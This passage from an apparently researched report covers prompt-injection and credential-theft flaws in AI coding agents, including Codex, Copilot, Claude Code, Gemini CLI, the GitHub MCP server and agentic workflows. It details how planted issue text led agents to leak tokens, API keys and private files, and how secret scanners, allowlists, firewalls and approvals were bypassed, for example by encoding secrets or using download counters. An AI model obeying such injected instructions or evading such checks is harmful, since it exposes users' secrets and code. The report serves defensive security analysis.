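BeyondTrust also examined the Codex programs that run on the developer's own computer, which save the user's login tokens in a file called `auth.json`. These tokens give access to the user's OpenAI account, not GitHub. But according to VPN Central's *OpenAI Codex flaw let attackers steal GitHub access tokens through command injection*, a thief who had them could request the user's task history from OpenAI's servers and extract GitHub tokens from the containers' logs.

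This route requires the thief to compromise the developer's computer first. That is plausible, because researchers at Aikido Security found a working JavaScript package that sent its users' Codex login tokens to an attacker, as The Hacker News reported. The GitHub tokens in the logs were short-lived, so the thief would have had to find a recent task.

### OpenAI's fixes

BeyondTrust reported the flaw on 16 December 2025. *The Branch Name That Stole Your Tokens* (Vaughan, 2026) lists the dates of OpenAI's response. OpenAI released a first fix on 23 December and a broader one on 30 January 2026. The January update checked branch names more strictly and made the shell treat special characters in them as plain text. It also reduced the GitHub tokens' permissions and lifetime. On 5 February, OpenAI confirmed the repair was complete and gave the flaw its highest priority rating.

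SC Media also reports that the first fixes came within a week and that OpenAI finished repairing its handling of branch names in January. BeyondTrust published its findings on 30 March, almost eight weeks after the flaw was closed, and Vaughan reports no evidence that anyone had exploited it. However, he wrongly says that the injected command read the GitHub token from `auth.json`, the login file on the developer's computer. The command captured the token during the download in the cloud.

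The flaw affected the ChatGPT website, Codex CLI, the Codex extension for code editors and the toolkit for building Codex into other software, because users could reach the cloud service through any of them. The flaw was in the service, so OpenAI could repair it on its own servers.

### What a better model would have prevented

RoguePilot worked only if Copilot accepted instructions from an issue, loaded a pull request, read a credential and wrote it into a web address. Loading the pull request was reasonable for someone working on the issue, but putting a credential into an address on an unknown server was not. A model with better judgement could have prevented the theft by refusing that step.

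In the Codex attack, the shell ran the injected command while the container was still downloading the code, before the agent had begun the task. The model had no chance to refuse the command, so even a model that never followed a stranger's instructions would not have prevented the attack. The researchers found an input that a conventional program had failed to check. They did not trick an agent, so the title of Expert Insights' *AI Coding Agents Can Be Tricked Into Leaking Your GitHub Tokens* (2026) is misleading.

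Programmers can prevent command injection, like SQL injection, by keeping instructions and data separate. In this case, they can pass the branch name as a separate value that the shell does not interpret. A language model does not keep instructions and data separate, so a vendor that relies on the model to reject malicious GitHub issues has to expect it to fail sometimes.

GitHub could protect the token without waiting for a better model. Two of the steps in RoguePilot, the symbolic link and the schema download, relied on conventional weaknesses that a programmer could remove. Fixing them would protect the token even if the model followed all of the attacker's instructions. A more resistant model would make such attacks rarer, but any malicious instructions that got past it could still exploit the same weaknesses.

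Many security tests for coding agents measure how often a model obeys malicious text. Codex could have passed such a test perfectly and still exposed its users' tokens. Finding the Codex flaw took the same kind of input-handling review that any web service needs. BeyondTrust similarly argues that companies should treat agents' containers as strictly as any other security boundary.

### How much a short lifetime helps

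Companies often limit the damage from stolen tokens by making them expire quickly. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise* describes long-lived tokens as a particular weakness and cites the 2025 Salesloft breach, in which stolen OAuth tokens led to the compromise of more than 700 organizations. The Codex token, by contrast, expired quickly. BeyondTrust's researchers soon noticed this and set out to steal and use the token before it expired.

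They succeeded by automating both steps, and their method worked against several users of the same repository. The injected command took the token just as the container began to use it, so most of the token's lifetime remained. Reducing that lifetime from a day to an hour would hardly hinder a script that copies repositories in seconds, and an agent needs a token that lasts at least as long as its task.

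Token expiry would also have given little protection while the malicious branch remained, because each new Codex task on that branch would have sent the attacker another valid token. The attacker would have kept access until someone removed the branch or fixed the flaw.

A short token lifetime is more useful against slower attackers. It makes tokens in old logs useless, gives little time to an attacker who works by hand, and prevents anyone from keeping a stolen token for months until the victim has something worth taking. Even so, an attacker with write access can use a few minutes to make a change that outlasts the token, such as altering an automated build job so that it exposes its secrets.

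A token's reach mattered more in these cases than its lifetime. The Codespaces token was valid for about a working day but usually covered one repository. The Codex token expired sooner but gave access to all the victim's code, which made it more useful to an automated thief. OpenAI narrowed the token's permissions and shortened its lifetime in January, and the narrower permissions probably helped more. A narrow token still exposes its own repository, and losing control of that one repository would be serious for the maintainer of a widely used project.

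### The browser editor github.dev

A third GitHub workspace, github.dev, opens a repository in a version of VS Code that runs in the browser. GitHub sends this editor an OAuth token so that the user can save changes and submit pull requests. In June 2026 the security researcher Ammar Askar described a way to steal this token that did not involve Copilot. His *1-Click GitHub Token Stealing via a VSCode Bug* reports that the token worked for every repository the user could access, including private ones.

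Askar placed a script in a notebook, a document that mixes text with code. VS Code displays notebooks in a sealed frame so that their scripts cannot control the editor. Keyboard shortcuts would normally stop working when the user clicked inside this frame, so the frame passed key presses on to the editor. The script could fake these key presses. Browsers do not let fake key presses type text, but the fake presses could still trigger the editor's shortcuts.

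The script used one shortcut to accept a suggestion to install an extension stored in Askar's repository. VS Code usually asks users whether they trust an extension's publisher, but it skipped this check for extensions stored in a trusted project, and github.dev treated every project as trusted. The extension added its own shortcut, which installed a second extension without the publisher check. The second extension took the token and listed the user's private repositories. Users only had to click a link, though those who had never been through github.dev's sign-in dialog would have seen it first.

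Askar gave a contact at GitHub one hour's notice on 2 June and then published a working demonstration, saying that Microsoft had handled his earlier reports of VS Code flaws badly. Publishing it put pressure on Microsoft but also gave attackers a method to copy before a fix existed. Microsoft responded the next day. It added a confirmation before notebooks open in the browser editor, stopped commands from skipping the publisher check, and then stopped notebooks from passing on key presses. A spokesperson told The Hacker News (2026) that customers did not need to do anything.

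Askar and Microsoft disagree about the desktop version of VS Code. Askar writes that it has the same flaw, although an attacker would have to persuade the victim to download the repository and open the notebook. Alexandru Dima, an engineering manager at Microsoft, said the issue did not affect the desktop version. Both statements could be true if Dima meant only the theft of the github.dev token. But the flaw Askar describes would be worse than that theft, because a malicious extension on the desktop can run programs on the victim's computer.

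Microsoft already knew about the token's wide reach. In a 2023 post about another VS Code flaw, Askar warned that github.dev came with a "fairly generous" token, and that an attacker who ran code there could read and change all of a user's repositories. He had raised the flaw's effect on github.dev with Microsoft that April, while the company was still assessing his report. The fixes he lists from June 2026 block the route he used to reach the token, but none reduces the number of repositories the token can access.

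## Coding agents in build pipelines and the secrets stored there

The tokens in Codespaces and Codex gave access to code. A build job often also holds publishing keys or passwords to a company's cloud servers. GitHub Actions has long had rules that keep these secrets away from strangers who propose code. Since 2025, researchers have shown that a stranger could use a coding agent to get around those rules.

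### Which jobs GitHub trusts with secrets

A workflow is a file in the repository that specifies what GitHub Actions should run and which event should start it, such as a new issue or pull request. When that event occurs, GitHub starts a job on a runner, usually a temporary machine, and determines which secrets the job can access.

Which secrets a job gets depends largely on where the code comes from. Strangers cannot add a branch to someone else's repository, so they propose changes from a fork. The ordinary trigger for pull requests, `pull_request`, runs the pull request's version of the workflow file, so a stranger can rewrite the workflow before it runs. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that this is why a job from a fork gets a read-only GITHUB_TOKEN and no other secrets. A maintainer may also have to approve the run, which stops strangers from wasting computing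 time.

A job that starts from a branch inside the repository can receive the secrets referenced in its workflow and a token that can change the repository. GitHub has less reason to withhold the secrets and token because the author of such a branch "already has write access", according to RunsOn, a vendor of Actions runners.

Some automation has to respond to strangers' pull requests with elevated permissions, for example to add labels. GitHub offers a second trigger for this, `pull_request_target`, which runs the project's own version of the workflow and gives it secrets. This is safe as long as the workflow never runs the stranger's code, but maintainers often set it up to download and test that code. Security researchers call the resulting attack a "pwn request", and GitHub (2026) traces several attacks on software projects to this technique.

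Copilot's coding agent, now called Copilot cloud agent, pushes its work to a branch inside the repository, so workflows on that branch are privileged. If the agent is working from a stranger's issue, it pushes code written at the stranger's request to a trusted branch, even though the stranger never had write access.

GitHub foresaw part of this problem. In April 2025, a month before the agent's public preview, GitHub (2025) announced that Copilot's actions would no longer start workflows automatically. Someone with write access has to approve each waiting run, and GitHub deletes it after 30 days if nobody does. GitHub took this mechanism from its treatment of forks, where approval is an extra precaution because a fork's jobs get no secrets even after approval. Jobs from Copilot's branch can get secrets, so approval was the only precaution there.

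### An issue that changed after the maintainer had read it

GitHub released its Copilot agent on 19 May 2025. Two days later, security researcher Adnan Khan reported a way to steal a repository's secrets through it. His *Copilot or Coconspirator* describes a three-part attack in which the attacker needed only to post a reasonable feature request that a maintainer would assign to Copilot.

Khan's issue asked for a document about humane software development. A maintainer could read it, find nothing wrong and assign it to Copilot. The attacker then had a few seconds to edit the issue before Copilot read it. Afterwards the attacker could restore the original text and delete the edit from the issue's history. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, because something can change after a system checks it and before the system uses it.

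Khan could have hidden his instructions without this race. He placed them at the end of a web address, where few people look, and found that an image's alternative text, which GitHub does not display, also worked until GitHub patched it. A careful maintainer could have found the instructions in either place, but the race made them impossible to see before the issue was assigned, even in its raw text. Khan argues that this made the flaw much more serious.

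The second link was the instruction, which asked Copilot to add a workflow that would check the style of incoming pull requests, a common kind of automation. The workflow used an outside component that Khan controlled, and he had worded the instruction so that the workflow would load every secret available to the repository. The agent cannot read the secrets that a repository stores for Actions, according to GitHub's application card, but the workflow it wrote would run as a separate job that could.

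Someone other than Copilot still had to start that job, because GitHub held back workflow runs that Copilot triggered but not runs of the same workflows triggered by other people. The attacker could do this by opening a pull request from a fork and targeting Copilot's branch instead of the main one. At that time, `pull_request_target` took its workflow from the pull request's target branch. GitHub therefore ran Copilot's new workflow immediately, with the secrets and a token that could change the repository, even though the maintainer had not merged anything or approved any run.

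This was a researcher's demonstration, and within two days of the report GitHub fixed the last step of the attack by stopping pull requests aimed at Copilot's branches from starting such workflows. It fixed the race condition in July and paid Khan a bounty for a flaw rated "High". GitHub made a broader fix on 8 December, when `pull_request_target` began to use only workflows from the repository's default branch, usually the main one. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) attributes this change instead to attacks that exploited outdated workflows, which projects had fixed on the default branch but not on others. The change also blocks Khan's attack through any other bot that creates branches.

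François Proulx of Boost Security found the Copilot flaw independently a few days after Khan. *Split-Second Side Doors* (Proulx, 2025) describes a wider class of such races, in which a bot, with or without a language model, copies a stranger's changes from a fork into a trusted branch of the main repository. Proulx first came across the problem in a bot used by NVIDIA.

Khan also told GitHub about a second route, and he is withholding the details until GitHub fixes it. It still worked when he tested it on 2 December 2025, more than six months after his reports. His post had not disclosed the details by July 2026. Khan writes that Copilot's users are no longer at risk from attackers who change issues and run workflows without approval, but this presumably applies only to the first report.

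### GitHub's stricter rules for Dependabot

Khan contrasts Copilot with Dependabot, GitHub's service for updating the outside packages a project uses. Like Copilot, Dependabot creates branches inside the repository. But GitHub treats the jobs Dependabot triggers as if they came from a fork, giving them a read-only token and none of the usual secrets, according to GitHub's *Troubleshooting failures when Dependabot triggers existing workflows*. Maintainers can store a separate set of secrets for Dependabot. GitHub restricts these jobs because an update brings in code from outside the project, which somebody may have tampered with.

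GitHub was already trying to keep such code out of privileged jobs more than three years before it launched the coding agent. In December 2021, GitHub (2021) began giving `pull_request_target` jobs triggered by Dependabot a read-only token and no secrets if the pull request targets a branch that Dependabot created. The change did not cover Khan's attack, in which an outsider triggered the job.

Under strict rules, workflows that try to change the repository fail when Dependabot triggers them, and tests that need a password can fail too. A coding agent depends more on test results than an updating service does, which may explain GitHub's choice. But many tests need no secrets, and many of the others could have used a separate set of low-value secrets.

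### Comment and Control

In Khan's attack the agent never held the secrets. But many projects run an agent, for example to review each pull request or sort new issues, inside a build job that also holds keys. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, who worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, published attacks on three such agents in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026). Guan named the method after "command and control", the channel through which attackers usually direct hacked machines. In these attacks, GitHub carried both the attacker's instructions and the stolen keys.

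Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that examines pull requests for security flaws, pasted each pull request's title into the model's prompt. It also gave Claude unrestricted use of tools and all of the job's environment variables. When Guan put instructions in a title, Claude listed the programs running on the machine and their environment variables, and the tool posted the list as a security finding under the pull request. According to *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026), an attacker could then restore an innocent title, close the pull request and delete the bot's comment.

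Google's Gemini CLI Action reads issues and their comments. Researchers added comments that imitated a trusted part of the prompt, and Gemini published its own API key in a comment.

Copilot was harder to attack because GitHub had added three barriers that did not depend on the model. Copilot removed sensitive variables from the shell in which the agent ran commands, scanned each change for secrets before uploading it, and used a firewall to limit outgoing connections. Guan got past all three. The program that had started the shell and an MCP server still had the secrets, and a list of running programs revealed them. Copilot encoded this list, so the scanner did not recognise any tokens in it. The agent then uploaded the encoded list to GitHub in a pull request, which the firewall has to allow because that is how the agent delivers its work.

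A maintainer had to assign the issue to Copilot but could not see the instructions, which were in an invisible comment. Trail of Bits had reported in August 2025 that GitHub removed such comments before passing issues to this agent, and according to Khan, GitHub's documentation describes the same filtering. Guan does not explain how his comment got through.

| Agent | Credentials reached | Vendor's assessment | Vendor's response |
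|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Anthropic API key and GITHUB_TOKEN | Critical, 9.4 out of 10; $100 bounty | Blocked the command that listed programs and added warnings to the documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action | Gemini API key | Accepted as a flaw, with no score reported; $1,337 bounty | Added protective instructions to the model's prompt |
| Copilot agent | GITHUB_TOKEN, a Copilot token, a personal access token and a one-time code for the job | A known "architectural limitation"; $500 bounty | Said it was exploring ways to restrict access to the variables |

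All three attacks were demonstrations, and the threat to a given project depends on its settings. GitHub withholds secrets from a fork's pull request by default, so an outsider could use the Claude attack only where maintainers had chosen to supply secrets, for instance through the `pull_request_target` trigger. In June 2026, GitHub changed its standard download step to refuse a fork's code in most jobs that use this trigger. It also announced a default policy that blocks the trigger in public repositories unless the owner allows it. Enforcement for existing repositories is due on 2 December 2026. Neither change stops an agent that starts when somebody posts an issue or a comment, as Gemini's did.

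The responses from Anthropic and Google did not change the tools available to the agents. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Guan thinks the attack on Claude would still work in principle with different wording, although he had not tried a full bypass. He argues that vendors should allow only the few commands an agent needs, because an attacker can usually find a substitute for any command a vendor blocks.

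A flaw in a related Anthropic product soon supported his view. On 29 April 2026, Microsoft's threat intelligence team reported that Claude Code Action, a more general tool for running Claude in build jobs, isolated shell commands but not the tool that reads files. That tool could open a system file containing the job's environment variables, including the Anthropic API key. In a laboratory test, the team got past both the model's safety training and GitHub's secret scanner by having Claude drop the first few characters of the key. Anthropic fixed the flaw on 5 May by blocking access to such files.

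Microsoft had started this work after seeing injection attempts in public repositories. In one, someone got a bot to add hidden code to a documentation page. The code would have stolen readers' login sessions if a maintainer had accepted the change. The repository was a copy of a well-known project, and Microsoft believes the attacker was using it to test the method.

None of the three vendors issued a public advisory or a CVE number for Guan's findings, as Lyons and The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* both report. This matters because projects often keep their workflows on one version of a tool until they hear of a reason to change. Guan told Lyons he knew of users still on a vulnerable version.

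### Attacks on the vendors' own repositories

Elad Meged, a researcher at Novee Security, attacked the repositories in which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI develop their own agents, with the default settings, so the vendors could not blame a customer for a badly configured workflow. He presented the results at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, an attendee's detailed notes on the talk, explains how the attacks worked.

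Anthropic's repository used Claude Code Action, which responds when somebody mentions @claude in an issue. Nobody is present to approve each command in a build job, so Anthropic had approved some in advance, including `git push`, which uploads changes. Commands also had to pass 23 checks for suspicious characters and patterns. Meged found that a standard option of `git push` can name a program to run at the receiving end, and that Git runs this program on the same machine if the destination is local. A command with this option passed every check, so he could take every secret in the workflow by opening one issue.

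Anthropic removed most shell commands from the action. Claude Code still ran more than 40 read-only commands without asking for permission, and a second list was supposed to keep them within the project's folder. That list included the usual command for printing a file but omitted one that prints the lines in reverse order, so Meged could read any file on the runner. Anthropic replied that it had never meant the restriction as a security barrier, but that it would be interested if he found a way to steal data. He then read the secrets from the environment variables and extracted them through a feature that published the agent's results in the job's summary, a route Anthropic later closed.

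For his third attack, Meged used a list of about 98 websites that Claude Code could visit without asking permission. One was Hugging Face, where anyone can publish an AI model and see how many times people have downloaded it. Meged set up 64 model repositories, one for each possible character of a secret. The agent requested a file from the repository that matched the first character, which raised that repository's download count. It then did the same for each remaining character. CamoLeak had also spelled out secrets with one address per character, but Mayraz needed his own server to log the requests, while Meged could read the secret from public counters. Vulners' *CVE-2026-54316 Claude Code* lists the flaw as affecting versions from 0.2.54 until 2.1.163.

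Google's repository used Gemini to sort every new issue, and the agent approved all of its own tool calls. Google had removed the secrets from the process that ran the agent's commands, but that process could still read the variables of its parent process. Guan had found the same mistake in Copilot. A list of permitted commands should have prevented the agent from reading those variables, but the software checked the list only when it set up the tools, not when they ran commands. By filing one issue, an outsider could obtain the secrets and the ability to change a repository that more than 100,000 GitHub users have starred. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that Google rated the flaw 10.0, the highest possible score, though the notes attribute a figure of about 10 to Meged. Google later redesigned how Gemini CLI decides what to trust when no user is present.

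OpenAI had split the work into two runs of Codex. The first classified an issue and had no access to credentials. A conventional program checked the classification, and a second run, which had access to a GitHub token, applied the label. But both runs used the same folder, and Codex treats a file there called `AGENTS.md` as standing instructions. OpenAI had meant to deny the first run any tools, yet an issue containing injected instructions could make it write this file. The classification passed the check, and the second run followed the attacker's instructions with access to the token. OpenAI moved the two runs into separate jobs with separate copies of the code, made the sandbox read-only and protected the file.

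Unlike Comment and Control, these attacks showed that the vendors' own engineers could not configure their agents safely, even though they knew about prompt injection and had built defences against it. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, attributes the results to failures in handing over trust, in which one part of the software decides that something is safe and another part acts on that decision with more power. OpenAI's repair deals with this directly, because the second run now inherits only the checked answer from the first. Anthropic's first two repairs closed particular routes but left the secrets within the agent's reach, and Meged found another route each time.

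### What a person can approve

Before anyone merges Copilot's work, a maintainer decides which issues to assign to it, and someone with write access decides whether workflows may run on the result. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025), since August 2025 the agent has acted on pull request comments only when someone with write access mentions it. This limits who can instruct the agent, but it still reads what strangers have written.

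The maintainer who assigns an issue sees the text as GitHub displays it at that moment. In Khan's attack the text changed after the issue was assigned, and in Guan's the instructions were visible only in the issue's source. More vigilance by the maintainer would have helped only against Guan's attack.

A person approving a workflow has better evidence, because they can read the code the agent has written. A careful reader might well have questioned a new workflow that handed secrets to an unknown component. But Khan's attack avoided this approval because an outsider started the job. Guan's attack on Copilot finished before the approval step, because the tokens were already in the pull request when anyone could first review it.

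Lyons reports that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code Security Review recommends requiring approval for all outside contributors. A maintainer who read Guan's title first would probably have refused to run the agent. But GitHub's guide mentions these approvals for `pull_request`, whose jobs get no secrets from a fork by default, and not for `pull_request_target`. The advice may therefore give the least protection to the projects most at risk. Anthropic's documentation also says to use the tool only on trusted pull requests, which excludes the code from strangers that most needs a security review.

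Approval also takes time, because Copilot cannot check whether the project's workflows pass until someone clicks a button, which may happen many times a day in a busy project. Khan expected developers to tire of this and write software to approve the runs for them, perhaps with a quick check by a language model. In March 2026, GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) made such software unnecessary by introducing a setting that lets Copilot's workflows run immediately, since waiting slowed its work. The setting is off by default, and GitHub warns that workflows may have access to secrets. If an administrator turns it on, an attacker no longer needs Khan's third link, because a workflow that Copilot has been tricked into writing can start when Copilot pushes it.

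Meanwhile, the number of approvals has grown. GitHub extended the rule to pull requests created by the general Actions bot (GitHub, *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved*, 2026). Workflows had not previously run on these pull requests, and projects had sometimes accidentally merged them untested. In July 2026, GitHub introduced another kind of approval, for changes that agents make to issues, such as adding labels or closing them (GitHub, 2026). The agent rates its own confidence, and GitHub automatically applies changes with a high rating. GitHub calls this "a workflow convenience, not a security control", because an agent with permission to change issues can skip the step. Maintainers who see several kinds of approval may not remember which ones offer protection.

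Projects can require approval from a second person before merging. The person who asked Copilot for a change cannot approve its pull request, according to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*. But anyone with write access can approve a GitHub workflow run, so a maintainer who missed hidden instructions in an issue can also approve the run.

Approval would work better if people had to give it less often. GitHub could run Copilot's tests immediately with a read-only token and no secrets, as it does for Dependabot, and ask for approval only when a job needs more access. Most runs would then need no approval, and maintainers would know that a request for it meant the job was about to receive secrets.

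## One agent reading public issues and private repositories: the GitLost flaw

Keeping secrets out of a build job does not protect private code that the job's agent can read. In two demonstrations, researchers extracted private data through agents that never revealed a password or token. Each agent could read private repositories and publish in a public one, where strangers can post issues.

### The GitHub MCP server

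In May 2025 Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, connected Anthropic's chat program Claude Desktop to a GitHub account through GitHub's MCP server. The account had several private repositories and a public one containing a Pacman game. The researchers posted an issue in the public repository with instructions for an agent. Then, acting as the owner, they asked Claude to look at the open issues. Willison later used this attack as his example of the lethal trifecta.

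Claude read the private repositories and submitted a pull request to the public one, where anyone could read it. According to Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), the pull request included the name of a private project, the owner's salary, and the owner's plans to move to South America.

The attacker did not need the user's token. The MCP server used it on Claude's behalf to read repositories the user owned and to open a pull request the user was entitled to open. Each request was valid, but combining a private read with a public write leaked the data. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* confirms that the attack did not rely on a bug in the MCP server, and Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server alone.

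Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each tool call by default, but the researchers suspected that many users choose "always allow", according to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*. Even a user who approved each call would have noticed the salary only by reading the pull request's text.

Invariant Labs proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session. Software outside the model would compare each tool call with the earlier ones and block any call to a different repository. This would have blocked Claude's first attempt to access a private repository, whatever instructions the issue contained. It would also prevent legitimate work across repositories, such as updating a program together with a library it uses. Invariant Labs had a commercial interest in the proposal because it offered software for enforcing such rules.

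GitHub took a narrower step in August 2025, when its MCP server began blocking secrets in tool calls that involve public repositories (GitHub, 2025). This can stop an agent from publishing a cloud key, but it would not have prevented the leak Invariant Labs demonstrated, because a salary or source code does not look like a key.

### What an agentic workflow is

GitHub Agentic Workflows lets an agent do similar work in a build job, with nobody present to approve its tool calls. GitHub introduced it in February 2026 and moved it to public preview on 11 June (GitHub, 2026). A maintainer describes a task, such as sorting new issues by topic, in ordinary language in a Markdown file, rather than listing fixed steps as in a conventional workflow. Settings at the top of the file specify which event starts the workflow, which agent runs it, what the agent may read and which changes it may make. GitHub's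 software converts the file into a GitHub Actions workflow, which runs Copilot, Claude, Codex or another agent.

GitHub designed the product assuming that injected instructions would sometimes control the agent. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the agent runs in a container without access to tokens. A separate gateway holds the GitHub token and runs the MCP server. The agent can read from GitHub but cannot write to it directly. To post a comment, it submits a draft, and other software limits the number of changes and removes secrets and unwanted links.

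A second model then checks the draft for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy violations, according to GitHub's *Security Architecture*. If the draft passes, a separate job posts it. This design addresses the main weakness behind Comment and Control, where the agents could read the credentials in their build jobs. But an agent without a token can still request private files through the gateway.

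### From a stranger's issue to a public comment

The security company Noma Security published the GitLost flaw on 6 July 2026. Levi, in *GitLost*, lists four settings that the demonstration needed:

- The workflow started when somebody assigned an issue.
- The agent read the issue's title and text.
- The agent could post a comment in reply.
- The agent could read the organization's other repositories, both public and private.

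The first three are ordinary settings for a workflow that answers issues. The last gave the agent something private to leak.

Sasi Levi, Noma's research lead, and his colleagues posted an issue that looked like a follow-up note from a sales executive and included a request for a private repository's README. Once the issue was assigned, the agent treated the issue's text as a task. It fetched the READMEs from both the public and the private repository through the MCP server and put their contents in its reply. The workflow posted the reply under the issue, where anyone could read it.

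A researcher demonstrated the flaw on Noma's own repositories. The private README contained only a title and a few words of description, but the agent could have fetched other private files the same way.

GitHub had guardrails against such requests, but Levi got around them by trying different wordings. MCP Directory's *GitLost* attributes the failure to the second model, which checks drafts. Levi's account, in which the model answered instead of refusing, is more consistent with a failure of the agent itself. Both may have failed, since MCP Directory reports that the comment appeared even though the check was active. The filter for secrets could not have stopped the leak because the README contained no secrets.

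Levi writes that an attacker only had to open an issue and wait, but with this trigger a person or an automation also had to assign the issue, which a stranger normally cannot do. MCP Directory reports that the researchers assigned it themselves. Levi says the attack worked with other triggers too, and if a workflow starts whenever someone opens an issue, the attack would need no help from a maintainer.

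### How many repositories one issue can reach

By default, an agentic workflow can read its own repository and public ones, according to GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations*. The built-in GITHUB_TOKEN cannot access other private repositories, so a maintainer who wants the workflow to read them has to add a personal access token or a GitHub App with wider access. When creating the personal access token, GitHub's instructions allow the maintainer to choose either selected repositories or all of them.

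Suppose an organization has 10 public and 40 private repositories, and runs a workflow like Noma's in one of the public ones. The table shows how many of the 50 repositories a successful injection could make the agent read.

| Token and setting | Repositories within reach | Private repositories among them |
|---|---|---|
| Organization-wide token, default setting | 50 | 40 |
| Organization-wide token, agent limited to the current repository | 1 | 0 |
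| Token for the workflow's own repository only | 10 | 0 |
| Token for one selected private repository | 11 | 1 |

The 10 public repositories add no leak risk, because the attacker can already read them. The organization-wide token exposes 40 private repositories to anyone whose issue the agent will act on, while the token for the workflow's own repository exposes none. If the workflow needs one private repository, a token for only that repository prevents the agent from leaking the other 39.

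The second row uses a setting called `allowed-repos`, which limits the repositories the agent's GitHub tools can access, even if the token has wider access. If a maintainer omits it, GitHub allows every repository the token can reach. Setting it to `current` would have stopped the agent from reading the private repository in Noma's demonstration, although the workflow would then not have needed the broad token.

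Noma's workflow could post only one comment per run, and GitHub limits a comment's length, so an attacker could not copy all 40 repositories with one issue. But the attacker could choose which files to request and open more issues to start more runs. The workflow could publish a whole file as ordinary text, whereas CamoLeak could only reveal private text one image at a time.

### A product flaw or a bad configuration?

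SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* describes GitLost as a defect in GitHub's product. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) instead emphasises the workflow's excessive permissions. Several developers objected on Noma's test issue. One, quoted by MCP Directory, argued that GitHub was not at fault because Noma had created a token for private repositories and chosen to give it to the agent.

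The default permissions support this objection, because an organization that had kept them could not have leaked another private repository this way. GitHub also states in its security documentation that its controls do not protect against leaks if someone assigns the wrong permissions when creating a token or configuring a workflow.

MCP Directory replies that researchers have to set up a vulnerable configuration to demonstrate what an attacker could do with it. It says the more useful question is how many organizations have a similar setup, and guesses that some do but gives no count. Such setups are at least plausible, because broad tokens are convenient. GitHub also promotes work across repositories, and its June announcement quotes an executive at the car retailer Carvana praising the product for "changes that span multiple repositories".

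The product also makes this mistake easy to miss. The settings at the top of Noma's workflow file requested only read access to its own repository and did not mention the broader token. According to GitHub's tools guide, a maintainer can store such a token under a special name, and the MCP server then uses it even if the workflow file does not refer to it. A colleague who reviewed only that file could reasonably conclude that the agent had no access to other private repositories.

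GitHub's integrity filter might have stopped an outsider's issue. In public repositories, it removes by default any content from people who are not owners, members or collaborators before the agent's tools return it. Levi does not mention this filter, so it is unclear whether an outsider's issue would have got past the default setting. The filter checks what the tools return, but a workflow can also put an issue's text directly into the prompt. GitHub removes suspicious links and formatting from that text, but this does not affect a request in plain English.

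Maintainers may also have good reason to turn the filter off. An agent that sorts public issues must read text from strangers, and GitHub tells maintainers in its FAQ to set the filter to `none` for such workflows. The agents most exposed to strangers are therefore likely to get the least protection from the filter.

The filter controls only what the agent reads. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, acknowledges that the filter "cannot prevent leaks across repos". To prevent them, the software would have to check whether the text in a comment could have come from a repository that the comment's readers cannot open.

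GitHub Next describes a way to do this, in which software attaches a label to data from each private repository. An agent that reads that data must carry the same label, and it can write only to places that also have it. In Noma's demonstration, the agent would have needed the private repository's label to read the README. The public issue would not have had that label, so the software would have blocked the comment, however the attacker worded the request.

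GitHub tracks these labels but does not yet use them to block writes. In March 2026, four months before Noma published GitLost, GitHub promised controls based on whether a repository is public or private. So it knew about the gap and released the public preview without closing it.

Another commenter quoted by MCP Directory blames the user, comparing GitLost to running strangers' pull requests in a build job that has access to secrets. But GitHub restricts jobs from forks, so it did not leave the pull request problem entirely to users. Even if a dangerous configuration is the user's mistake, it can still justify making the product safer.

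GitLost is best described as an unsafe configuration that GitHub supports without an adequate barrier. It does not affect every agentic workflow, because the default token cannot read other private repositories. But when an organization deliberately gives an agent access to several repositories, that does not mean it intends to publish their contents. In an interview for *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi describes the problem as a mismatch between where an agent's permissions apply and where its input comes from.

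### GitHub's response

Noma told GitHub about the flaw before publishing it and proposed adding a warning to the documentation about sharing keys between repositories. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported in July that GitHub had not added the warning and had not answered questions from the technology news site The Register. Callahan's *GitLost* (2026) says that GitHub did update its documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration, but does not say when. Neither account reports a code fix.

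Before GitLost became public, GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026), published on 11 June, announced that agentic workflows could run Copilot with the built-in GITHUB_TOKEN instead of a stored personal token. Maintainers still need an additional credential if the agent has to read other private repositories, so the change does not prevent GitLost.

As of 7 September 2026, GitLost had no CVE number and no reported real-world attacks, according to *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026). The gateway logs the agent's tool calls, so an organization can check those logs for signs of an attack. A workflow that read a private repository and then commented on a stranger's public issue would be worth investigating.

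## Copilot in the terminal, and where GitHub says its responsibility ends

In the first week of October 2026, the security company Adversa AI published a test in which Copilot CLI, the agent that runs in a developer's own terminal, read one web page and then sent a file of production secrets to an outside server. GitHub declined to treat this as a vulnerability. The dispute resembled the one over GitLost three months earlier, when developers argued over whether GitHub or its customer was to blame.

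### One web page and a production secrets file

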